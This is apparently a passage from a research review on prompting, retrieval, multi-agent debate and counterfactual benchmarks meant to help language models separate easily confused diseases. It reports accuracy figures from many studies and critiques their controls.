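The second and third instructions amount to filling in a table, with a row for each finding and a column for each disease. Intelligence analysts use a similar table in a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst marks each piece of evidence as consistent with, inconsistent with or not applicable to each hypothesis. Evidence that is consistent with every hypothesis does not help the analyst choose between them. *Before the Action* (2026), which tests how well language models generate hypotheses, includes this method among its analytical techniques.

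In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) turned this into a rule that a program can apply. They wanted to map how a model reaches its predictions, and one of their tasks was to classify patients as having migraine, sinusitis or influenza. For each patient description, the model labeled concepts such as headache with the diseases they supported. A headache might support migraine and sinusitis but not influenza. The program kept a concept only if it supported some but not all of the diseases in more than a third of the descriptions. This removed concepts that rarely came up or that fit every disease.

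Such a filter would suit a contrastive prompt, but yes-or-no entries don't show how large each difference is. In the invented example, the filter would remove the three shared symptoms and leave one row, marked for B, which would make a nearly even choice look settled. A better table would show roughly how often each symptom occurs in each disease, and its first row would show how common the diseases are.

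### Asking for a wrong answer, or showing one

Two methods from outside medicine also go by the name "contrastive". Yao (2024), in *Large Language Models are Contrastive Reasoners*, added one sentence to the prompt: "Let's give a correct and a wrong answer." A second prompt then extracted the final answer from what the model had written. These are the average accuracies of GPT-3.5 over five runs on a set of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and two sets of general-knowledge questions:

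| Prompt | GSM8K | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 14.4% | 65.0% | 71.3% |
| Step by step | 75.6% | 60.7% | 69.0% |
| A correct and a wrong answer | 73.2% | 67.4% | 73.8% |

The largest gain, from 14.4% to 73.2% in mathematics, comes mostly from writing out any reasoning at all, since the step-by-step prompt did slightly better than the contrastive one. The five-to-seven-point improvement over step-by-step reasoning on the general-knowledge questions is more relevant to the effect of contrast. On tasks that require tracking a sequence of changes, such as a coin that several people may flip, the contrastive prompt did worse than the step-by-step one.

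It is unclear how much the model compared the two answers. The prompt generally worked better when the model gave the correct answer first and the wrong one second, but a wrong answer written second cannot have influenced the first. The wrong answer could help only when the second prompt extracts the final answer. Otherwise, the improvement would have to come from the instruction itself changing how the model approaches the question. Yao also examined 120 problems that the method got wrong. In 91 of them both answers were wrong, and in another 23 the model had labeled the correct answer as wrong. In a differential diagnosis, the first group would correspond to leaving the correct disease off the list, and the second to choosing wrongly between two candidates on it.

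Contrastive chain-of-thought prompting gives the model worked examples that each pair a correct explanation with a wrong one. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 four such examples, generating the wrong explanations automatically by shuffling the numbers or names in the correct ones. Adding the wrong explanations raised accuracy from 69.2% to 79.0% on GSM8K and from 55.8% to 66.2% on StrategyQA.

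In a preliminary experiment, Chia and colleagues tried five kinds of wrong explanation on two sets of questions. Average accuracy was 55.0% without any wrong explanations, 60.8% with ones that contained a genuine error of logic, and between 64.3% and 66.6% with shuffled or irrelevant ones. These results don't fit well with the idea that the model learned which mistakes to avoid, because realistic mistakes should then have helped most. The extra text may have helped in some other way, for instance by making the expected format clearer.

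For diagnosis, the natural version is a pair of solved cases that look alike but have different answers. Two patients might both have chest pain and a raised troponin, one from myocarditis and the other from an infarction, with an explanation of which finding decided each case. MedPrompt's examples, by contrast, may all have the same diagnosis. There seems to be no published test of such pairs, so it is not known whether they would avoid making differential diagnosis worse, as MedPrompt did.

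### Supplying the material for a comparison

When a model lacks information about how two diseases differ, retrieval-augmented generation can supply it. A program searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. For easily confused diseases, this search has the same weakness as a tally of symptoms, because a document about the wrong disease may match the case almost as well as one about the right disease.

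Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Ruling Out to Rule In*, addressed this by having a model write two short texts before the search. One describes the likely answer, H⁺, and the other describes its closest mimic, H⁻, with the details that rule it out. The program then scores each document d by

score(d) = similarity(d, H⁺) − λ × similarity(d, H⁻)

where λ sets the size of the penalty for resembling the mimic. In one question, an antiviral drug relieves a man's tremor, stiffness and slow movement. A search using only H⁺, a description of Parkinson's disease, returned mainly reports of drugs that had caused such symptoms, and the answering model chose ribavirin, a well-known antiviral. With viral encephalitis as the mimic, the search found documents on amantadine, an antiviral that also treats Parkinson's disease, and the model answered correctly.

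On medical licensing questions, three answering models scored 51.5%, 49.2% and 53.1% with this method. They scored 44.6%, 46.0% and 51.6% with HyDE, an existing method that searches for texts resembling a likely answer and has no mimic. The gains were much larger on yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, which have less to do with diagnosis. The contrastive method also generated less text, about 303 tokens per question compared with 2,926 for HyDE, so extra computation doesn't explain its higher scores. But the two methods used different prompts and combined their texts differently, so the mimic may not account for the whole difference.

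The study also shows that models have difficulty choosing a useful rival. A physician reviewed 50 pairs of texts and set aside three with an invalid H⁺. Only nine of the other 47 pairs had a mimic that described the alternative a clinician would most need to rule out. Thirty mimics were plausible but easier to dismiss, and eight were poor, including some that only paraphrased H⁺. The final answer was correct in six of the nine cases with the best mimics, 12 of the 30 with plausible ones and three of the eight with poor ones.

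When the two texts have nearly the same meaning, subtracting one from the other removes useful information along with the misleading part. Kim and colleagues therefore shrank the penalty as the texts became more similar. This raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but it weakens the contrast between diseases with the most similar descriptions, which are often the ones that most need separating.

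Another approach is to store the differences between diseases in advance. *MedRAG* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph that groups diseases with similar symptoms and lists features specific to each, written with a language model's help. For a new patient, the system finds the closest group and adds its distinguishing features to the prompt, along with records of similar patients. On a hospital dataset of chronic pain with 33 possible diagnoses, adding the stored differences raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 60.4% to 73.2%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 43.4% to 66.0%.

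The test set was small, probably 53 patients, since most of the percentages without the stored differences are multiples of 1/53. GPT-4o's gain therefore amounts to about seven patients. On DDXPlus, the system's accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 66.8% for the best competing method. With the stored differences, GPT-3.5 named the exact disease more often, but its accuracy on the broad category of disease fell from 83.0% to 70.6%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the fine distinctions confused the smaller models. The stored differences add both medical knowledge and a comparison, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

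### Reference images chosen for contrast

*DoubleTake* (Patel and Patel, 2026) applied the idea to medical images using MediConfusion, a set of 176 pairs of images that look alike. Both images in a pair come with the same question and two possible answers, but the correct answer differs. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing would score 25%.

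For each image, a program picks three others from a large collection of published medical figures. It measures similarity by converting every image into a list of numbers and comparing the lists.

- The anchor is the most similar image, excluding near-duplicates.
- The hard negative comes from the images ranked 20th to 200th in similarity, and is the one least like the anchor.
- The boundary probe comes from those ranked 200th to 1,000th. It has the highest value of (w + 1) × s(query, probe) × (1 − s(probe, anchor)), where s is similarity and w is the number of words that its caption shares with the question.

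Where it can, the program also takes the three from different articles, because figures in one article often show the same condition.

The model compares the patient's image with each reference in turn. It lists three findings in the patient's image and two to four relevant differences, then votes for an answer or abstains, and states its confidence from 0 to 100. The program adds up the confidence behind each answer. If the totals differ by at least 30, it picks the answer with the larger total. If they are closer, it calls the model again to read the written findings and decide. The program abstains if the combined total is below 50. Finally, if both images in a pair get the same answer, or one of them is a close call, the model looks at the two images together and can revise its answers.

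With Gemini 2.0 Pro, the method answered 43.75% of pairs correctly, compared with 29.55% when the model answered directly. With GPT-4o, the score rose from 18.75% to 27.84%. Removing parts of the method shows where the gain came from with Gemini:

| Version | Both images correct | Single images correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no references | 29.55% | 61.93% |
| Full method | 43.75% | 64.20% |
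| Three most similar images as references | 30.68% | 51.42% |
| No hard negative | 31.82% | 51.14% |
| No boundary probe | 32.39% | 52.56% |
| No joint look at the pair | 27.84% | 59.94% |

The choice of reference images mattered. Replacing the three contrasting images with the three most similar ones, with the rest of the procedure unchanged, lost 23 of the 77 pairs that the full method got right. Accuracy on single images also fell close to chance, well below the accuracy of answering directly without references.

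The last row is more damaging because, without the joint look, the method got 49 pairs right, three fewer than the direct answer. The whole improvement therefore depended on the model seeing both images of a confusable pair, but a physician examining one patient has no second image with the opposite answer. Patel and Patel acknowledge that such pairs may not be available elsewhere. The score may also be somewhat optimistic, because no other confidence thresholds tested on the same pairs beat the default settings, and nearly all of them scored between 37% and 42%.

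The references are also less informative than a textbook comparison, because the model never sees their captions and isn't told which disease each one shows or whether that disease is one of the two possible answers. "Contrast" here means that the images differ by a program's measure. Giving the model a labeled reference case for each candidate diagnosis would be closer to how a physician uses an atlas.

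### Contrastive learning changes the model itself

All these methods change the model's input but not the model itself. Contrastive learning, despite the similar name, is a training method. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it in *MKeCL* to separate diseases that doctors easily confuse, such as myocarditis and myocardial infarction.

They began with BERT, a small language model that converts a text into a list of numbers. They trained it on 41,626 questions from medical licensing exams and 2,585 facts from a medical database. Each exam question has one correct option and several wrong ones that experts designed to be tempting. Training pulled the numbers for a question towards those for its correct answer, and pushed them away from those for the wrong options and for answers to other questions. In simplified form, the quantity that training reduces is

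loss = −log [ e^sim(q, a⁺) / ( e^sim(q, a⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, a⁻) ) ]

where q is the question, a⁺ the correct answer, a⁻ a wrong one, and sim their similarity. The researchers then trained the model further on patient records from five hospitals, covering 193 diseases. To diagnose a new patient, it picks the disease whose numbers are most similar to those of the record. It never writes out a comparison.

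As a control, the researchers trained the model on the same questions and facts by having it fill in missing words. After further training on 1% of the hospital records, the contrastive version had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false diagnoses) of 60.7, compared with 50.6 for the control. With all the records, the scores were 90.5 and 89.7. Contrastive training therefore helped mainly when patient records were scarce, as they are for rare diseases. These results are weak evidence about prompting, because a model told to compare diseases can only use distinctions it has already learned.

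### Whether the instruction itself helps

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of instructing a model to compare candidate diagnoses. Such an experiment would keep the cases, candidates and amount of computation the same, and change only whether the prompt includes that instruction.

The closest test is by Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), who built a reference collection called the Contrastive Diagnostic Wiki for *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* A language model read published case reports and extracted the final diagnosis, the diseases that competed with it, the findings they shared and the findings used in the reports to tell them apart. The researchers then gave five models 200 cases, each with ten candidate diagnoses, and changed only what the models received from the collection. In one version, the models received pages found by a simple word search. In another, they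 received the same content rearranged to show which findings each pair of candidates shared and which separated them. The full version also followed links between pages as new findings arrived.

| Model | No pages | Plain pages | Same pages, arranged by contrast | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63.0% | 67.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54.0% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 68.5% |
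| Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 54.5% | 59.5% | 63.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 66.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.5% | 80.5% | 84.5% | 86.5% |

Arranging the pages by contrast added another 4 to 6 points, slightly more than the plain pages had added. That is a net gain of only 8 to 12 cases per model, but all five models improved. This is the best evidence that comparison helps when the information stays the same.

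Even so, it does not test the instruction to compare candidates, because every version asked the models to explain which competing diagnoses the evidence distinguished. The versions differed in whether the models had to work out the contrasts from the pages or received them ready-made. The correct disease was also always among the ten candidates, so the most common failure of a contrastive prompt, in which the correct disease is missing from the list, could not occur.

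The instruction alone may do less, because models may already weigh candidates against each other without being told to. Liao and colleagues only listed the candidates and asked for the letter of the best one, yet conflicts between findings that supported different diseases still accounted for 46 to 52% of the strength of the effects they measured, depending on the dataset. Part of this follows from their measure, which subtracts the score of a disease's closest rival from its own. Newer models may also compare candidates during inference-time reasoning, whether or not the prompt asks them to. Yao and Chia and colleagues reported gains in models that did not reason this way by default.

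A proper test would start from a fixed list of candidates. One group of runs would compare them in pairs, and another would assess each candidate separately at the same length. A third could use the same amount of computation to generate repeated answers and take a majority vote. *Social Chain of Thought* uses this last kind of control, comparing five models that discuss a case over seven rounds with 35 separate answers from one model. The test's results should be reported separately for cases in which the correct disease was on the list.

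## Giving each candidate disease its own advocate

Researchers can run several copies of a model and have each argue for a different candidate disease, instead of asking one model to compare them all. Each copy, called an agent, has its own instructions and receives only the information the program passes to it. Researchers hope that an agent arguing for one disease will bring up evidence that a model already anchored on another would miss.

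### How MLAD works

*A Layered Debating Multi-Agent System for Similar Disease Diagnosis* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system of this kind called MLAD. In one example, a patient has had a sore throat for several days, and the possible answers are pharyngitis, tonsillitis, strep throat, a narrowed esophagus and acid reflux. MLAD first reduces the record to pairs of terms and values, such as "symptom: sore throat". It then gives each agent a profile of one disease from a medical knowledge graph, a database that links diseases to their symptoms. The agent doesn't have to choose that disease, so an agent with the tonsillitis profile may still pick pharyngitis.

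Agents that picked the same disease combine their reasons into one report. The groups then read one another's reports, and each agent must argue for its diagnosis "rather than the other possible diseases", which makes this step a contrastive prompt. Agents can also consult the knowledge graph, a search engine or GPT-4, for example to check how two candidates differ. Each agent then keeps or changes its diagnosis, and the cycle repeats.

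The debate ends when all the agents vote for the same disease. If the diseases stay tied for more than three rounds in a row, a new agent casts the deciding vote. A debate can last at most ten rounds, and about 72% of debates reached full agreement within that limit.

The debating prompt includes a worked example in which a 31-year-old man has a sudden severe headache, vomiting and signs of irritation in the membranes around the brain. One expert diagnoses bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm in the basilar artery. The other diagnoses only the bleeding, because no scan has shown an aneurysm. The second expert is right not to go beyond the record. But the first diagnosis is a more specific version of the second, so the example illustrates caution more than how to find a feature that distinguishes two diseases.

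### A test with confusable answers

Exam questions usually include some wrong options that are easy to rule out, so Zhao and colleagues rewrote the options in two sets of five-option questions called JarvisD2. One set has 10,953 questions in Chinese and the other has 248 in English. Some replacements came from the knowledge graph, from language models' suggestions and from the same section of ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Others were diseases that affect the same part of the body as the correct one or differ from it in severity. Three medical researchers had to agree that each replacement was plausible and similar to the correct disease, but a worse answer. Hunyuan, Qwen2 and GPT-4 then voted on which options to use.

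With the new options, the accuracy of six language models fell by an average of 18.3 percentage points in Chinese. The paper reports a fall of 17.3 points in English, but the scores in its results table give an average fall of 22.8. Some of the fall may be due to how the options were chosen, because three of the six models had helped choose them. Diseases from the same ICD-10 section misled the models most often in both languages.

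MLAD recovered part of the loss. These are the scores on the harder questions:

| Model | Chinese, alone | Chinese, MLAD | English, alone | English, MLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan | 83.7% | 86.5% | 50.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2 | 78.7% | 85.0% | 56.5% | 65.2% |
| ChatGPT | 39.2% | 52.7% | 29.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4 | 60.0% | 66.3% | 53.2% | 60.3% |
| MedPaLM-2 | 59.0% | 64.9% | 40.3% | 58.3% |
| Huatuo2 | 67.2% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 53.2% |

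The average gain was 8.5 points. For GPT-4 in English, the gain amounts to about 18 more correct answers, whereas the new options had reduced its correct answers by about 78. MKeCL, the small model trained by contrastive learning, scored only 24.6% in Chinese and 28.6% in English, where guessing would score 20%.

All six language models are now old, and newer ones may gain less from such a system. *MeDxAgent* (2026), which tests a different multi-agent system for diagnosis, reports a gain of 10.3 points with GPT-4o but only 2.3 with Grok-4.1 and 3.0 with DeepSeek-V3.2.

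MLAD's debate seems to have helped with diagnosis questions in general, rather than with confusable diseases in particular. If it worked mainly by finding what separates confusable diseases, it should help more with the harder options than with the original ones. In Chinese it did, with an average gain of 7.6 points compared with 3.2, but three of the models had already scored between 89% and 98% on the original questions, which left little room to improve. In English, where there was more room, the gain was 9.4 points with the harder options and 9.7 with the original ones.

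MLAD could also miss the correct disease, even though it was always one of the five options, because the agents debate only diseases that at least one of them picked at the start. These initial picks included the correct disease at least 80% of the time for every model, and 98.9% of the time for Huatuo2. Hunyuan, GPT-4 and ChatGPT typically started with fewer than two candidates, so on many questions their agents agreed from the start and had nothing to debate. Even when an agent named the correct disease, the others often failed to recognize it.

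*Social Chain of Thought* describes a panel of five specialist agents that can propose further diagnoses during their debate. A final round prompts them for any dangerous disease still missing from the list. With every model except the smallest, the panel found 4 to 12 percentage points more of the diseases on physicians' lists than a single agent did. The smallest model did worse with the panel. However, longer lists tend to score higher on this measure, and a round that only adds diseases can hardly lower the score.

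### Agents that follow the majority

Zhao and colleagues also tried a free debate, without the discussions within and between groups, and accuracy was 3.6 points lower than in the layered version. Agents in the free debate could see how many others supported each disease, and they often switched to the most popular one even when it was wrong. In the layered version, agents knew which diseases were under discussion but not how much support each had, and they conformed less. Because the free debate also removed the grouping, the 3.6-point difference can't be attributed to visible support alone.

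Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) measured this conformity more directly in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*. Three agents answered medical examination questions separately, read a summary of all three analyses, and voted again. When the first vote split two to one and the dissenter was correct, it switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59 to 72% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. When the dissenter was wrong, it switched in 63 to 78%. For Qwen3-32B on US licensing questions, the two rates were 71.9% and 76.4%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, so a switch was almost no evidence that the agent's first answer had been wrong.

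Discussion therefore made the panel look more certain than it should have. Qwen3-32B's agents were unanimous on 81.2% of the licensing questions before the discussion and 96.8% after it, but the accuracy of their unanimous answers fell from 89.9% to 84.5%. Replacing the summary with the agents' full analyses didn't help, since correct dissenters still dropped their answers about two thirds of the time. Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording the votes before any discussion and using them to decide which answers a clinician should review.

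An agent that switches its answer may not have been persuaded. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models on questions that depend on an intermediate fact. Agents that had switched to the majority's answer still represented the fact behind their original answer, even when the researchers hid that original answer from them. The questions were not medical, but the result suggests that a unanimous panel can conceal disagreement.

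The final summary can also remove a correct minority view. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) used an automated auditor to examine 14,400 cases from six medical multi-agent systems. In 98% of cases, agents at some point repeated earlier views instead of going back to the evidence. In 29%, the final answer relied on an agent's assigned specialty rather than on the evidence in the case. In 5%, a wrong consensus overrode a correct minority. In one of those, a radiology agent noticed that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged, but the system followed two agents that called them normal.

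Keeping agents apart prevents conformity, but they can still make the same mistake. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, drew eight separate answers to each question from a small model, Qwen3-8B. All eight agreed on 746 licensing questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). The researchers then searched for documents that contradicted the shared answer and asked again. Across their tests, wrong answers changed in 14.0 to 26.5% of cases and correct ones in 3.3 to 5.5%. Contrary evidence therefore helped to identify wrong answers, although most of them didn't change.

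Training may reduce conformity without stopping agents from correcting their mistakes. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) trained agents to choose which other agents to take into account. On a set of school mathematics problems, correct agents switched to a wrong majority's answer 12.5% of the time, compared with 43.3% in an ordinary debate. Wrong agents switched to a correct majority's answer 84.2% of the time, compared with 65.2%. It is not yet known whether this carries over to diagnosis, where it is often less clear which argument is right.

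### Two advocates and a judge

MLAD lets agents drop a disease before any of them has argued for it. CARE, a system by Zhao, Hauke and colleagues, avoids this by assigning one agent to each disease from the start. *Can Agents Distinguish Visually Hard-to-Separate Diseases in a Zero-Shot Setting?* (February 2026) calls this method contrastive adjudication and tests it on two pairs of conditions that look alike in images. Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, can resemble an atypical nevus, an unusual-looking but benign mole. On a chest X-ray, pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) can resemble pneumonia.

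For a skin image, one agent lists the visible evidence for melanoma and another lists the evidence for a nevus. Neither may give a diagnosis. A third agent, the judge, receives both lists and the image. It rejects claims that the image doesn't support and decides which of the remaining arguments is stronger. It may not add evidence. In one case, the melanoma agent reported "marked internal chaotic asymmetry" in a mole that was symmetrical overall. The judge rejected the claim and correctly chose the nevus. In another, the nevus agent listed a fragmented structure as evidence for a nevus, but the judge recognized it as evidence for melanoma.

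The tests used 509 skin images (252 of melanoma and 257 of atypical nevi) and 1,739 chest studies (878 with edema and 861 with pneumonia). All three agents were copies of Gemini 3 Flash.

| Method | Skin | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Majority of three separate answers | 68.6% | 60.1% |
| One model checking itself, three passes | 71.9% | 61.0% |
| CARE, judge without the image | 73.9% | 61.8% |
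| CARE | 77.6% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, one answer | 74.1% | 70.9% |

CARE gained 11.1 points over a single answer on the skin images and 4.4 on the chest studies. But a single answer from the larger Gemini 3 Pro still beat CARE by 6.3 points on the chest studies. Zhao, Hauke and colleagues conclude that the system is not ready for clinical use. It misjudged about 114 of the 509 skin images and more than a third of the chest studies.

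Even those scores come from simplified cases. The researchers excluded patients who had both edema and pneumonia, so the judge never had to conclude that both advocates were right. They took the chest labels from radiologists' reports, and some skin diagnoses were not confirmed by a tissue sample. Each pair of conditions had about as many cases of one as of the other. In a clinic where one condition is far more common, a judge that weighs only the visible evidence would not account for how much likelier that condition is from the start.

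### Contrast, knowledge, tools or computation

Multi-agent systems usually change several things at once, as Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Consilium*. They generate more text and use different prompts, and some also retrieve information, so a higher score doesn't show that the argument between agents caused it.

CARE's controls separate some of these. A single model that checked its own answer over three passes used as many calls as CARE and produced 5.4 of the 11.1 points gained on skin images, so extra computation could account for about half of that gain. It explains much less of the chest result, where self-checking added 0.8 of the 4.4 points. CARE used no outside tools or reference material, so the rest of its gain can't have come from new medical knowledge.

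It still isn't clear that contrast explains the rest. When the judge saw only the two arguments, it beat self-checking by 2.0 points on skin images and 0.8 on chest studies. Most of CARE's lead over self-checking appeared only when the judge could also look at the image. A useful control would give the judge two neutral descriptions of the image, with neither agent assigned to a disease. If that version did as well, the benefit would come from checking claims against the image rather than from having agents argue for different diseases.

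The formula that the CARE paper offers to explain its method doesn't settle the question either. It writes S(x, E) for how well a list of evidence E fits the image x, and has the judge choose the disease y with the largest value of

S(x, E_y) − S(x, E_other)

With two diseases, this difference is larger for A than for B exactly when S(x, E_A) is larger than S(x, E_B). A judge that scored each list separately would therefore reach the same diagnosis. The formula is only an illustration, since CARE works entirely through prompts. If comparison helps, it must change how the judge reads the evidence.

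MLAD's gains are harder to explain because its agents also received disease profiles and could use tools. Zhao and colleagues found that the structured patient facts and the tools each raised accuracy. Free debate scored 3.6 points lower than the layered arrangement, while MLAD's average gain was 8.5 points, so more than half of the gain apparently didn't depend on the layers. Some of it may have come from GPT-4, since agents running on ChatGPT could use it as a tool and it scored 23 points higher than ChatGPT on the harder English questions. The questions came from public collections, so a web search might also have found the answers. The study didn't test a single model with the same profiles, tools and number of calls.

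There is a theoretical reason to expect more from knowledge and tools than from discussion. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) writes Y for the correct answer, C for everything a single agent can see, and M for the messages that agents pass along. If the messages are based only on C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The messages can't contain more information about the diagnosis than the case itself, and a summary may contain less. CARE's results fit this, since taking the image away from the judge cost 3.7 points on skin images and 2.8 on chest studies. A look-up tool escapes the limit because it brings in information from outside the case. Discussion can still help in practice, because the inequality describes an ideal reader and a real model may overlook a finding until another agent mentions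 it.

Comparisons that account for computation have had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues found that a majority vote over five separate answers was 0.9 to 4.4 points more accurate than their nine-call panel on the licensing questions, though the smallest difference could be due to chance. The panel also used 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens. *ClinicalAgents* (2026) reports a multi-agent system that beat a vote over seven runs of a simpler procedure, 0.511 to 0.458, with about 22% of the tokens and both using GPT-5.2. The paper attributes this to how the agents revise their conclusions in light of the evidence, so a well-designed system may help more than repeated answers.

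Debate between agents can also make diagnosis much worse. In *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Almasoud (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 302 rare-disease cases. One agent proposed a diagnosis, a critic had to find evidence against it even if the diagnosis was strong, the first agent replied, and a judge decided. With half credit for near misses, the debate scored 27.3% and a single agent scored 48.5%. The correct disease came up in 44.0% of the debates, so the judge often failed to choose it. The loss was greatest where the diagnosis was easy. On allergic diseases, the single agent scored 10 out of 10 and the debate scored 4.

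This critic had to attack one diagnosis, whereas CARE's advocates each made the case for a specific rival. The judge's instructions, as printed, mention the exchange but not the patient's record, which would have left the judge unable to check the critic's claims. The devil's advocate in *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) has a narrower task. It may vote to remove a diagnosis only if it can give a specific counterargument from the clinical note, and must otherwise vote to keep it.

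## Changing the decisive finding to see whether the diagnosis changes

Comparing two diseases is useful only if the finding that separates them can change the diagnosis. Researchers can test this by changing that finding, keeping the rest of the case the same, and asking the model for a diagnosis again. If the model still gives the old diagnosis, it may have matched the case to a familiar pattern and ignored the detail that no longer fits, an error known as the Einstellung effect.

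*MedEinst*, released in January 2026, applies this test to 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in. He is short of breath, with a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. In the original case, called the control, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the altered case, he has had a clot in a deep vein instead, and the correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism. Both versions mention that relatives have had a collapsed lung. The model in this example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

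### Building the pairs

The researchers built the pairs from DDXPlus, the synthetic patient dataset, in four steps:

1. From 226,814 patients, they kept those whose simulated disease and its closest rival were nearly tied, with probabilities less than half a percentage point apart in the dataset's reference differential.
2. A language model rewrote each patient's record in the first person.
3. A model found the phrase that most strongly suggested the original disease over the rival, using only the dataset's lists of typical symptoms. It then chose a finding of similar weight that is typical of the rival, and rewrote one sentence to swap them.
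4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the altered case. A pair stayed in the benchmark if at least two of them accepted the new diagnosis.

Four board-certified physicians then reviewed a random sample of 1,500 pairs. They answered seven yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether both cases were plausible and whether the edit was minimal. They passed 96.1% of the pairs, and the researchers revised or dropped the rest. The reported figures are slightly inconsistent, because a pair had to pass all seven questions and only 94.3% passed one of them. Still, obvious faults seem to be rare. The paper doesn't report how well physicians diagnose the cases themselves, so we don't know how many of the altered cases a physician would get right.

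### What the scores count

Let N be the number of pairs and C the number of controls that a model diagnoses correctly. Let B be the number of pairs in which it gets both cases right, and K the number in which it solves the control but gives the old diagnosis for the altered twin. The three scores are

baseline accuracy = C / N

robust accuracy = B / N

bias trap rate = K / C

GPT-5 had a baseline accuracy of 54.30%, or about 2,923 controls solved. Its robust accuracy was 15.78%, or about 849 pairs, so it diagnosed the altered twin correctly for 29% of the controls it had solved. Its bias trap rate was 51.87%, so it kept the old diagnosis for about 1,516 of those controls. It named a third disease for the remaining 558 or so (19%). These cases count as failures in robust accuracy but not in the trap rate.

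The last two columns below follow from the other three in the same way. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Baseline | Robust | Trap rate | Twin right, if control solved | Third disease, if control solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.30 | 15.78 | 51.87 | 29 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.58 | 10.97 | 60.90 | 20 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.09 | 12.36 | 42.98 | 29 | 28 |
| Kimi K2 | 47.82 | 12.46 | 47.12 | 26 | 27 |
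| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.20 | 11.32 | 46.12 | 27 | 27 |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.12 | 11.28 | 54.19 | 26 | 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.25 | 11.86 | 43.46 | 29 | 27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.51 | 11.40 | 43.32 | 28 | 29 |
| MedGemma-27B | 40.92 | 11.68 | 53.88 | 29 | 18 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45.03 | 7.18 | 66.10 | 16 | 18 |
| Lingshu-7B | 14.93 | 3.20 | 36.74 | 21 | 42 |

A low trap rate doesn't always mean that a model used the new evidence. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, has the lowest trap rate in the table, but it got only 21% of the twins right. It diagnosed a third disease about twice as often as GPT-5 did.

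The researchers also used GPT-5 to sort three models' errors by the written reasoning behind them, and human experts checked a subset. In just over 35% of GPT-5's own errors, the reasoning never mentioned the altered finding, which the paper calls blindness. In 43% it mentioned the finding but made too little use of it ("underthinking"), and in 22% it explained the finding away to keep the old diagnosis ("overthinking"). Although the paper describes the last two figures as shares of the cases in which GPT-5 mentioned the finding, they are more likely shares of all errors, because the three figures add up to about 100%. If so, making a model list every finding would directly address only about a third of the errors. A finding left out of the reasoning may still have affected the answer.

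### ECR-Agent: checking each candidate against the evidence

The same paper proposes a remedy called ECR-Agent, which runs on Qwen3-32B. It works as follows:

1. The model lists five candidate diseases from its first impression. Separately, it extracts the patient's findings and marks each as present, absent or missing.
2. For each candidate, the agent loads a stored map of that disease's features. It searches medical databases for more, including "pivot" findings that help to separate the candidates.
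3. It labels how each piece of evidence bears on each candidate, for example as a match or a conflict.
4. It asks what else the patient should have if a given disease were the right one. It rereads the case for any finding it had not matched, and penalizes the disease if the finding still isn't there.
5. The model makes the final choice from its first impression, the labeled evidence and similar cases that the agent solved earlier.

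Each candidate d also gets a score:

S(d) = α × m − β × c − γ × x

In the score, m is the number of matches for that candidate, c the number of conflicts and x the number of missing expected findings, while α, β and γ are fixed weights. The score gives every match the same weight and ignores how common each disease is, as a tally of matching symptoms does, but it also counts evidence against a disease. Separating pivot findings from general ones partly makes up for the equal weights, because the instructions for the final choice rank a candidate with a matched pivot finding above one with only general support.

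The paper's evidence table for the young man with chest pain shows how the counting can go wrong. It lists four matches for pulmonary embolism. For a collapsed lung, it lists two matches, one missing finding and one finding that rules it out. If every weight were 1 and the last item counted as a conflict, the embolism would win by 4 to 0. This is the intended answer, but several entries are wrong or unfair:

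- The agent credited the man with a previous collapsed lung, which he has only in the control.
- It counted his sudden breathlessness twice in favor of an embolism.
- It treated his old clot as ruling out a collapsed lung, although a person can have both.
- It penalized the collapsed lung because no scan had shown one, but didn't penalize the embolism, which no scan had shown either.

The last mistake confuses "not mentioned" with "absent", even though the agent had labeled the two separately in the first step.

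The researchers tested how much each part of the agent contributed. "Structured reasoning" below means the steps above without any learning from earlier cases. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns can again be calculated from the others.

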